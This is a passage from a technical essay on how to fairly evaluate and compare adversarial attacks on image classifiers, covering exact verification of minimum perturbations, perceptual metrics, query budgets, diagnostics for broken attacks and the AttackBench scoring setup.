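- Record a failure as infinitely far away. The mean is then useless, but C's median is still 1. This works as long as fewer than half the images fail.
- Record a failure as some large fixed distance. With 10, C's mean is 3.25, and with 100 it is 25.75, so the choice of number decides the result.
- Compare the attacks only on images where both succeeded. This is fair to both, but it drops the hard images, where they may differ most.

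Experimenters also need a rule for images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Carlini and Wagner note that an attack free to choose any wrong class doesn't have to change these images at all, so their distance is 0. If they make up 20% of the images and are included, the mean distance is 20% lower than for the other images alone, and the median equals the 37.5th percentile of the other images' distances.

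Brendel and colleagues used the median perturbation size for $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$, and accuracy at a fixed budget for $L_\infty$, because the main $L_\infty$ attacks use a fixed budget and most attacks for the other norms are minimum-norm attacks. They set each budget so that the best attack would reduce the model's accuracy to roughly 50%, because good and bad attacks are hard to tell apart when accuracy is near zero or near clean accuracy. They gave no score in some comparisons for two attacks that had too few successes.

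Brendel and colleagues' own attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, usually far from the original, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. In untargeted tests on the defended MNIST network, its median $L_2$ distance was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.59 for DDN, another $L_2$ attack. On an undefended ImageNet network, the medians were 0.13 for their attack, 0.14 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.24 for DDN. Carlini–Wagner's median was therefore close to the best known result on the ImageNet network but nearly three times the best known result on the MNIST network, even after Brendel and colleagues had tuned its settings. We can't tell from comparing attacks how far 1.15 is above the true minimum.

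### Finding the true minimum

For small networks, exact verification can find the smallest adversarial change. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output $y=\max(z,0)$ for an input $z$. Each unit is either on, with $y=z$, or off, with $y=0$. For a fixed set of on units, the network is linear up to the logits, and finding the smallest change in $L_\infty$ or $L_1$ is a linear program. The problem is hard because the set of units that are on at the nearest adversarial example is not known in advance.

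Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided unit a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$, four constraints describe it exactly:

$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a)$$

With $a=1$ these force $y=z$, and with $a=0$ they force $y=0$. A solver then searches over settings of the $a$ variables. To avoid trying every setting, it lets some of the variables take fractional values, which gives an easier problem whose answer is a lower bound on the true minimum. If this bound is larger than the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, the solver can discard all the settings the easier problem covers. When the lower bound over all settings equals that distance, the example is proven to be the closest possible, up to a small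 numerical tolerance.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a different exact method, Reluplex, which determines whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance. They ran it repeatedly in a binary search until they knew the minimum distance to within 0.001. Their MNIST network was tiny, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They tested 10 images with each of the 9 wrong classes as a target, 90 cases in total, and started each search from the result of a Carlini–Wagner attack.

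In $L_\infty$, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network. In those cases, the mean distance was 0.042 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.038 for the true minimum, and the average improvement per case was 11.6%. On a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, it finished 81 cases, with means of 0.211 and 0.193 and the same average improvement. The gap was much larger in some cases. For one image of a 9, the true minimum was 21% to 47% better, depending on the target class, because gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. Random starting steps didn't help much. A small step in the right direction did, but choosing that direction requires already knowing where the nearest adversarial example is.

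In $L_1$, only 6 cases finished on the ordinary network. Their average improvement was 34.9%, but the mean distance fell by only 11%, from 1.94 to 1.731. These two figures can differ a lot, especially with so few cases, because averaging percentages gives an image with a tiny distance as much weight as one with a large distance.

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger test, with about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine networks per dataset, of about 1,900 to 80,000 parameters each. They compared the distances found by seven untargeted attacks with the exact minimum in $L_\infty$, which they computed with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. For attacks that need a budget, such as PGD, they searched for the smallest budget that worked. The table gives results for their slower, more thorough settings, averaged over the nine networks. "Excess" is how far the attack's mean distance was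 above the mean true minimum, and "close" is the share of images on which the attack came within 1/255 of the true minimum.

| Attack | MNIST excess | MNIST close | CIFAR-10 excess | CIFAR-10 close |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIM | 10.9% | 53.6% | 20.0% | 80.3% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 51.8% | 19.4% | 77.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 48.0% | 10.7% | 90.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 58.8% | 508.7% | 42.7% |
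| DeepFool | 21.6% | 44.2% | 6.1% | 95.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 28.2% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Uniform noise | 414.5% | 0.8% | 1,206.8% | 2.5% |
| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 79.8% | 2.2% | 98.4% |

(DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image and steps to the nearest boundary. Brendel–Bethge is the attack that moves along the boundary.)

PGD beat Carlini–Wagner on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10, so even an exact reference doesn't give one ranking for all networks. Brendel–Bethge on MNIST behaved like attack A in the four-image example. It came close to the minimum more often than any other single attack, but its mean was only fourth best, presumably because it was sometimes far off. Removing it also hurt the combination most, raising the excess from 4.1% to 6.8%. Its very poor mean on CIFAR-10 seems to be due to its settings, since the excess was 50.6% with fewer iterations but steps 100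 times larger.

The best result from all seven attacks came very close to the true minimum, which gives some support for using a group of attacks to estimate that minimum on larger models. But the networks were small and weak, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified only 32% to 56% of test images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to exclude cases where the solver didn't prove a minimum in time, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If the images that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the true gaps are larger than the measured ones.

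### How a small gap in distance becomes a large gap in success

An excess of 10% can push an attack over the budget on images whose true minimum is just under it. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST with four networks of the same design, each trained to resist a different $L_\infty$ budget. For every test image, they either found an adversarial example within the budget or proved that there was none. The error rates below include images that the network misclassified without any attack.

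| Budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of new errors PGD found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. For example, at a budget of 0.4, PGD could have caused new errors on 22.85% of the images (48.98 − 26.13) but caused them on 13.09%. Comparing total errors, 39.22% against 48.98%, makes PGD look better than it was, because the classifier got more than half of the 48.98% wrong without any attack.

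Tjeng and colleagues then sorted the vulnerable images by their true minimum distance. PGD with one random start almost always succeeded when the minimum was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the budget. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to an error, and fewer starting points lead to one when the nearest error is at the edge of the allowed region. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that many of its minimum distances lie just below the budget. The network would look robust when tested with PGD but would still have errors within the budget. More random starts should find some of the missed errors.

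*E-Globe* (2026) also tested attacks with a fixed limit on the size of the change, using the first 100 CIFAR-10 cases in its test. It measured how close each method came to the worst possible network output within that limit, not the size of the change itself. PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, but its gap to that worst output was often above 0.2. A slower optimisation method kept the gap below 0.005.

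### Why exact methods don't reach large networks

If $k$ units are undecided, they have up to $2^k$ on/off patterns. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In practice, the running time depends more on the number of undecided units than on the total number of units. Tjeng and colleagues tested two networks that each had 4,804 units but were trained differently. One had an average of 121 undecided units per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

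The same approach let them handle a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at a budget of 8/255. The network had been trained to be easy to verify, so only about 1,900 units were undecided for a typical image, and the solver ran out of time on just 0.31% of images. However, that training also made the network misclassify 73% of unaltered images. The solver only had to check one budget, which is easier than finding the minimum distance. Larger budgets leave more units undecided. Computing Marro and Lombardi's full set of minimum distances on much smaller networks took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on a single processor core.

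Newer tools can verify more than earlier ones, but allowing slightly larger changes still takes much more computing time. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks against changes to a few pixels. On one network with 512 units, it proved robustness for all 90 images it tried with 3 changed pixels, but for only 29 of 46 with 6, and its average time rose from 0.3 to 53.7 seconds. A 784-pixel image has about 300 trillion possible sets of six pixels. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have millions of ReLU outputs, so the smallest known change for them is still only an upper bound on the smallest possible change.

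### Does a small change look small?

The smallest possible change under a norm may not be the one a person is least likely to notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly. Papers therefore often add one of three image-quality measures.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the simplest. For $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}$$

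in decibels, with higher meaning closer to the original. Moving every pixel by 2/255 gives 42 dB, and moving every pixel by 32/255 gives 18 dB. For images of one size, PSNR is only $L_2$ on another scale, so it ranks any two changes exactly as $L_2$ does and adds nothing about perception.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. If $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightnesses of a window before and after the change, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, then

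$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

averaged over all windows. The usual constants for pixel values from 0 to 1 are $C_1=0.0001$ and $C_2=0.0009$, and identical images score 1. Take a flat grey window with brightness 0.5. Brightening every pixel by 0.03 gives an SSIM of 0.998. Brightening half the pixels by 0.03 and darkening the other half in a checkerboard gives 0.5. Both changes have the same size in all four norms and the same PSNR, but the second adds a texture where there was none. If the window already has a strong texture of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the checkerboard is unrelated to it, the score is about 0.99. This fits the common experience that noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

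LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal activations, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. It can capture patterns that SSIM misses. But the network may itself be vulnerable to adversarial changes, so an attack that directly minimises LPIPS could reach a low score with a change that people easily see.

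### A study in which success hardly depended on size

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested how these measures relate to attack success on four medical image datasets, covering tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They used four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin). The seven attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, three variants that steady or average the gradient, and an ensemble attack that combines gradients from several models. They made each attack on one model at five $L_\infty$ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and tested it on all models of the same family, which gave 3,500 combinations.

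Across all of them, the correlation of success rate with $L_2$ size was 0.03, with PSNR −0.04 and with SSIM −0.11. SSIM and $L_2$ had a correlation of −0.96 with each other. Success rates barely moved as the budget grew 16-fold:

| | Lowest success rate over the five budgets | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convolutional, attacked directly | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Convolutional, transfer | 75.5% | 79.0% |
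| Transformer, attacked directly | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Transformer, transfer | 91.4% | 92.8% |

For a fixed model and a perfect attack, success can only stay level or rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At a budget of zero, success must be 0% on the images the model first got right. Curl and colleagues' conclusion that success and distortion are largely independent, and that this is a basic property of the measures, therefore can't be true in general. If success is flat from 2/255 upwards, either it rose before 2/255 or it was already above 0% at a budget of zero.

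An early rise is plausible for the direct attacks, since a change of 2/255 is often enough to make an undefended network misclassify nearly every image. The transfer results are harder to explain this way, because they are flat well below 100%.

The models are a more likely explanation. Curl and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet and did no further training on the medical images. ImageNet has no classes for stages of retinal disease or types of skin lesion, so the models could not have learned the right labels. The success rate included every image misclassified after the attack, even those misclassified before it, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on the unaltered images. A model guessing at random is wrong 80% of the time with five classes and 89% with nine. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have success rates similar to those in the transfer tests.

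Other details are consistent with this. Six of the attacks, from single-step FGSM to the most elaborate gradient-averaging variant, had transfer success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although they differ a lot in strength. The ensemble attack reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from all the models in a family, apparently including the one it was tested on, so this wasn't a true transfer test. On the chest X-rays, both direct and transferred attacks on the transformers succeeded 100% of the time.

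The near-perfect rank correlation between PSNR and $L_2$ (−1.0000) follows from the formula above, since all images were 224 by 224 pixels. Because most of these attacks push many pixels to the limit, $L_2$ mostly reflects which of the five budgets was used. The weak correlations are therefore largely a result of the flat success rates. The simplest check would be to run the same models with a budget of zero. If the "success rate" is already around 80%, the flat curves reflect mistakes the models make on unaltered images. If it is close to zero, the success rate rises at budgets below 2/255, and testing smaller budgets would show this.

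## Were the attacks given equal effort, and did they run properly?

An attack can appear stronger than another simply because it had more computing time or because the other had a bug. Papers usually report effort as the number of iterations, or updates to the image. Counting queries is more informative, with each forward or backward pass through the model counted as one query. A PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so a 20-step attack makes 40 queries per image. Running it from 10 random starts takes 400. If the experimenter also tries eight step sizes and keeps the best result for each image, the total is 3,200, but the experimenter may still report the attack as "20-step PGD".

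Two attacks with the same number of iterations can also differ in how much computation each iteration takes. Some defences add randomness to the model, so the attacker averages the loss over many random copies of the image at every step. Against one defence with a very noisy loss, Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 copies, which would increase the queries in a 100-step attack from 200 to about 400,000. Black-box attacks compute no gradients, so an iteration may need only a forward pass.

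The amount of computation in a query can also vary. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, found that the values inside a ResNet-18 hardly change between attack steps after the first few. Their version of PGD therefore recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a chosen threshold, and otherwise reuses the old output. When they used it for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, they got comparable results with 30% of the usual computation. An attack like this could take more steps than ordinary PGD and still use less computation.

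Wall-clock time includes everything an attack does, but it depends on the model and the hardware. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against several models, using the same graphics card. The attack made about 5,800 queries per image against both a small convolutional network and a large transformer, but took 9 minutes for the first and 101 minutes for the second. Queries are usually the better unit for comparing attacks on one model. AttackBench, for example, caps every attack at 2,000 queries per image.

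### Query–success curves

A single query limit can still favour one attack, because some attacks make progress quickly at first and others keep improving for longer. A query–success curve avoids this by plotting the result against the number of queries used. The result can be the model's accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, or the median distance for a minimum-norm attack.

Brendel and colleagues drew these curves for their boundary-following attack and its main rivals on six models. In $L_2$, their attack generally came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. In $L_\infty$, PGD was slightly ahead at first, because the boundary attack uses its first few queries to find a starting point, but the boundary attack was generally ahead after around 10 queries. A comparison at 5 queries and one at 50 could therefore rank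 these two attacks in opposite orders.

These curves don't count the queries used for tuning. Brendel and colleagues plotted each attack's result using the best settings they had found for each model and number of queries. They tried up to 96 settings per attack (96 for Carlini–Wagner), with five repetitions of each. This is a fair way to find out how good each attack can be, but someone limited to 20 queries can't first try 96 settings. The best settings can also change from one point on a curve to the next, so there may be no single run that follows the whole curve.

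They measured how much the extra runs helped. Their full version used eight settings and five repetitions, each of 1,000 steps, and kept the smallest change for each image. With one setting instead of eight, performance fell by only about 4% for their attack, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. With one setting and one repetition, it fell by 15% to 19%. The repetitions seem to have mattered more than the settings, at least when the one remaining setting suited the model. Using the same setting for all models reduced Carlini–Wagner's performance by another 16% but did not reduce their own attack's. A learning rate ten times too large or too small reduced Carlini–Wagner's performance by almost 50%. A paper that runs Carlini–Wagner with default settings may therefore be comparing its new attack with a much weaker version than the same code could provide.

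### Has the attack stopped improving?

A query–success curve should eventually flatten. If it is still rising at the last query, the experiment has measured only how far the attack got before it stopped, and more steps would increase the success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the step size and the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel value needs 8 steps to move from its original value to the edge of its allowed range, and 16 to move from one edge to the other. A five-step attack that starts at the original image can't use the whole budget. With this budget and step size, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks often need over 100,000 queries. Carlini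 and colleagues also cite a white-box attack that needed a million steps.

The number of steps an attack runs can decide whether a defence looks good. One ensemble defence had a robust accuracy of 48% in its original evaluation, which used 10 steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps instead, its robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't ensure equal effort. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially between attacks and between defences. It recommends running attacks with random starts several times on each image. Once PGD has stopped improving, running BIM as well is unlikely to add much because the two are so similar, so it makes more sense to use the queries for a different kind of attack.

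### Which loss changes the label soonest?

In their 2020 paper on L-BFGS, BIM and Carlini–Wagner, Ozbulak and colleagues counted how many steps targeted attacks with different losses took to first change the label to the target. They attacked a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images for each loss. They compared the step directions of L-BFGS (the cross-entropy gradient, "CE"), BIM (the sign of that gradient, "CE-sign") and Carlini–Wagner with $\kappa=20$ (which uses two logits, "M-logit"). They also added a fourth, "Logit", which follows the gradient of the target's logit alone.

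They ran the comparison twice. In the "equal multiplier" experiment, they multiplied each direction by 0.0005 and added the result to the image. In the "equal perturbation" experiment, they rescaled every step so that the absolute changes to all the pixel values added up to 5. The table gives means and standard deviations, with the time in seconds for 250 steps.

| | Equal multiplier: steps | Time | Equal perturbation: steps | Time |
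|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CE | 114 ± 71 | 4.25 ± 0.3 | 55 ± 28 | 5.6 ± 0.1 |
| CE-sign | 80 ± 37 | 4.05 ± 0.2 | 116 ± 52 | 5.6 ± 0.1 |
| Logit | 134 ± 72 | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 80 ± 47 | 5.7 ± 0.1 |
| M-logit | 126 ± 73 | 4.30 ± 0.27 | 95 ± 52 | 5.8 ± 0.1 |

CE-sign went from fastest to slowest. The standard deviations are large because some images are much easier to attack than others. But with 1,000 images, the standard error of each mean is only one or two steps, so chance can't explain the reversal.

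The first experiment mostly measured step size. Taking the sign turns every non-zero entry of the gradient into 1 or −1, and the raw entries are usually much smaller than that, so CE-sign moved the image much further in each step. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that using the same multiplier for each attack is unsuitable for comparing speed, and that sign-based attacks are wrongly thought to be fast. They also found that the loss hardly affects the time per step, with M-logit the slowest by no more than 6%. They attribute Carlini–Wagner's slowness to its long search for the most effective perturbation.

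Their second conclusion, that CE-sign is the least effective of the four at equal perturbation, depends on how the perturbation is measured. A sum of absolute pixel changes is the $L_1$ norm, but the sign step is the best step under the $L_\infty$ norm, as *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) had already explained. Under an $L_1$ limit, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient, as the formulas in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) show. In the two-pixel example from earlier, a sign step with an $L_1$ size of 1 raises the margin by 3.5, and a gradient step of the same size raises it by 3.57. With an $L_\infty$ size of 1, the sign step raises it by 7 and the gradient step by 6.25.

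We can work out the same thing for a whole image. Let $g$ be the gradient over $n$ pixel values. For steps of equal $L_1$ size, the gradient step changes the loss more than the sign step by a factor of

$$\frac{n\,\|g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_1^2}$$

which is never below 1. So under this rule, plain CE could not lose to CE-sign on the first step, whatever the network. If the gradient's values follow a normal distribution, the factor is $\pi/2$, or about 1.6. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values, it is 2. The measured ratio was 116/55, or 2.1. This calculation covers only one step and treats the loss as linear, but it suggests that the scaling rule alone could explain most of the gap.

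If the steps had equal $L_\infty$ size instead, the sign step would make more progress in the first iteration, by a factor of $\|g\|_1\|g\|_\infty/\|g\|_2^2$. This factor is more than 3 for normally distributed gradient values and a standard ResNet-50 input of 224 by 224 pixels. Ozbulak and colleagues themselves noticed that CE-sign produced much smaller $L_\infty$ changes than the other losses did. Their result is therefore weak evidence against BIM or PGD under an $L_\infty$ budget, which those attacks are designed for. The comparison between CE, Logit and M-logit is less affected, since none of them takes the sign.

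The reported settings are also hard to reconcile. CE-sign is the same attack in both experiments, except for the step size. In the second experiment, each step changes the image by a total of 5, or 0.000033 for each of its 150,528 pixel values. That is 15 times less than the 0.0005 in the first experiment, yet the attack needed only 1.45 times as many steps. Unless most of the movement in the larger steps was wasted, one of these settings probably isn't what the experiment used. A better test would fix a budget in one norm, tune the step size separately for each loss, and plot success against queries.

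### Recognising a broken attack

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and the success rate looks the same either way. A flat query–success curve doesn't settle it, because an attack that is stuck also stops improving. Carlini and colleagues list results that should make an experimenter suspicious:

- An iterative attack does worse than a single-step attack.
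- The success rate falls as the budget grows.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random noise within the budget causes errors that the attack missed.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.

Some results show that an attack is broken because no model could achieve them. For example, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

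Pintor and colleagues turned checks like these into six indicators that a program can compute while an attack runs:

| Indicator | When it is triggered | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Approximate the faulty part of the model when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many random points |
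| Silent success | The attack found an error but returned a later image that the model classifies correctly | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far improved by at least 1% of its whole range in the last 10 steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model used for the attack but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
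| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no size limit | Change the loss |

They tried these on seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and then repaired the attacks accordingly.

| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanished in rounding | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy loss | 67% | 9% |
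| Random input transformations | Very noisy loss | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Gradients too small to make progress | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, and stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

Attacking an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with 100 steps of PGD triggered none of the indicators. For most of the defences Pintor and colleagues chose, others had already shown that the original evaluation was wrong, so the table shows that the indicators can catch known mistakes. Two sound evaluations are too few to tell how often the indicators raise false alarms.

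They then attacked six more recent defences with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All six triggered the last indicator, and they concluded that these evaluations were unreliable too. But a model triggers this indicator if the unlimited attack fails on even one of 10 images, and for five of the six models it failed on between two and five. APGD also scales its random start to the budget, so with no limit it may begin from an image that is mostly noise, which could make it fail for reasons that don't apply at 8/255. I would take these six results as a reason to try other attacks on the models, not as evidence that the published accuracies are far off.

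### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points around the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
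2. Run the points through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover a similar range to the old ones.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should succeed on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

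Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the remaining two. For one of them, the original attack had found a planted example on only 4% of images because a bug let the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1%. The other defence had a detector for adversarial inputs, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that also targeted the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

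The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this, because the modified network always classifies the image correctly before the attack. In the other, the test was too easy, and random guessing found a planted example on more than 75% of images.

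The test's difficulty therefore matters, and the experimenter can adjust it. Adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the edge points makes the test harder, while adding edge points makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. Almost any attack would eventually pass this way, so they also run a random search with about as many samples as the attack makes queries. If the attack doesn't do much better than the random search, passing is only weak evidence that it works properly.

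All 13 original evaluations turned out to be weak, so the experiment shows how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it would reject a good one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defences they targeted. This can happen because a few adversarial examples are enough to show that a model is vulnerable, even if a better attack would have found more. Showing that a model is robust, or that one attack finds nearly all the errors, requires a strong attack.

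### How much effort can be saved?

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first is APGD with cross-entropy. The second, APGD-T, targets the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 one at a time, using a loss built from logits. The third, FAB-T, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the last, Square, is a black-box attack that changes random squares of the image. Melis and colleagues measured what each attack adds. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, with the average number of queries per image in brackets.

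| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APGD | 28.6% (196) | 38.8% (186) | 40.3% (195) | 64.3% (142) |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% (1,440) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.8% (1,262) | 75.6% (629) |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% (3,290) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.9% (2,848) | 75.6% (1,267) |
| + Square | 32.2% (6,683) | 41.4% (5,792) | 41.9% (5,755) | 86.5% (1,818) |

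On the first three models, which are adversarially trained, stopping after two attacks saves about 78% of the queries and misses at most one image in 1,000. Stopping after one attack saves 97% but misses 16 to 36 images. On k-winners-take-all, whose gradients are misleading, Square broke 109 images that the three gradient attacks had missed. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the first two attacks for ordinary robust models, and the full set when the experimenter suspects a problem with the gradients.

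They also report that random starts and averaging over random transformations make little difference. The evidence on averaging is weak, because turning it on raised APGD's query count only from 196 to 197, whereas averaging over even two copies of the image at every step would have roughly doubled it. Averaging seems to have affected little more than the first step. With 2,000 copies per step and other fixes, Pintor and colleagues cut the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 67% to 9%.

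Checking for bad gradients first takes few queries. The unstable-predictions indicator needs about 100 forward passes on each of 10 images, or 1,000 queries, and k-winners-take-all triggered it on all 10. By comparison, running Square on the WideResNet took about 3.4 million queries and produced no new errors.

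## How can fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks be ranked on one scale?

Even with the same number of queries, PGD returns a success rate at one budget, while Carlini–Wagner returns a list of distances. A robustness curve can show both results on one scale. It plots the model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, so it starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner.

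One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve. Let $d_a(x)$ be the size of the smallest successful change that attack $a$ found for image $x$. It is 0 if the model gets the image wrong anyway, and infinite if the attack fails. With $N$ images, robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is above $\epsilon$:

$$\rho_a(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[d_a(x)>\epsilon]$$

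A fixed-budget attack gives only one point of the curve per run, so the experimenter has to run it at many budgets.

Dong and colleagues used such curves in 2020 to compare defended models, running 15 attacks on 16 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Dong's team compared the curves by eye, as Cinà and colleagues point out. That works when one curve lies below the other everywhere, but curves often cross. In the earlier four-image example, attack A needed changes of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and attack B needed 3 on each. A's curve drops to 25% at a budget of 1 and stays there until 9, while B's stays at 100% until 3 and then drops to zero. To rank A and B, we have to decide how much weight to give each budget.

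AttackBench makes that decision with a formula based on the area under the curve.

### How AttackBench runs the attacks

The 102 implementations cover 20 attacks and come from six public libraries and from the code of the attacks' inventors. The benchmark has nine target models. The five for CIFAR-10 are:

- C1, an undefended WideResNet-28-10
- C2, a network with a certified defence
- C3, an adversarially trained network that also learns to give attacked images low confidence
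- C4, the k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients are misleading
- C5, a recent network that combines adversarial training with extra generated data

The four ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Every attack on a CIFAR-10 model uses all 10,000 test images, and every attack on an ImageNet model uses the same 5,000 random validation images. An attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, even for the targeted attack APGD-T.

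Cinà and colleagues count queries without editing the attack code by wrapping the model in a small program. The attack calls the wrapper as if it were the model, and the wrapper counts forward and backward passes separately for each image. Each image gets 2,000 passes, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. After that, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running without crashing but can't make any more progress.

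The wrapper also stores the closest misclassified image the attack has produced so far, so a success is recorded even if the attack doesn't return it. It identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its pixels, so results from different attacks can be matched even if the images came in a different order.

For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench also searches for the smallest budget at which the attack works on each image, using ten runs in total. The first run uses a budget of 1/255 in $L_\infty$, 1 in $L_2$, 10 in $L_1$ or 100 in $L_0$. The budget doubles after a failure and halves after a success until one budget has worked and another has failed. The remaining runs then repeatedly try the midpoint between them.

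Suppose an image needs an $L_\infty$ budget of 2.6/255. The runs at 1/255 and 2/255 fail, and the run at 4/255 succeeds. Each of the seven remaining runs halves the gap between the failing and successful budgets, narrowing it from 2/255 to about 0.016/255. But the ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200, enough for 100 steps. A result for "PGD" in AttackBench therefore comes from a 100-step attack run ten times, while an experimenter who only cares about 8/255 could use all 1,000 steps at that budget.

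Cinà and colleagues otherwise kept each implementation's default settings, but they shortened Carlini–Wagner so that its whole search fits into 2,000 passes. They did this because most versions of the attack use 10,000 steps by default and repeat them to find a good value of $c$.

### From a curve to a score

The area under an attack's curve, up to some largest budget $\epsilon_0$, is

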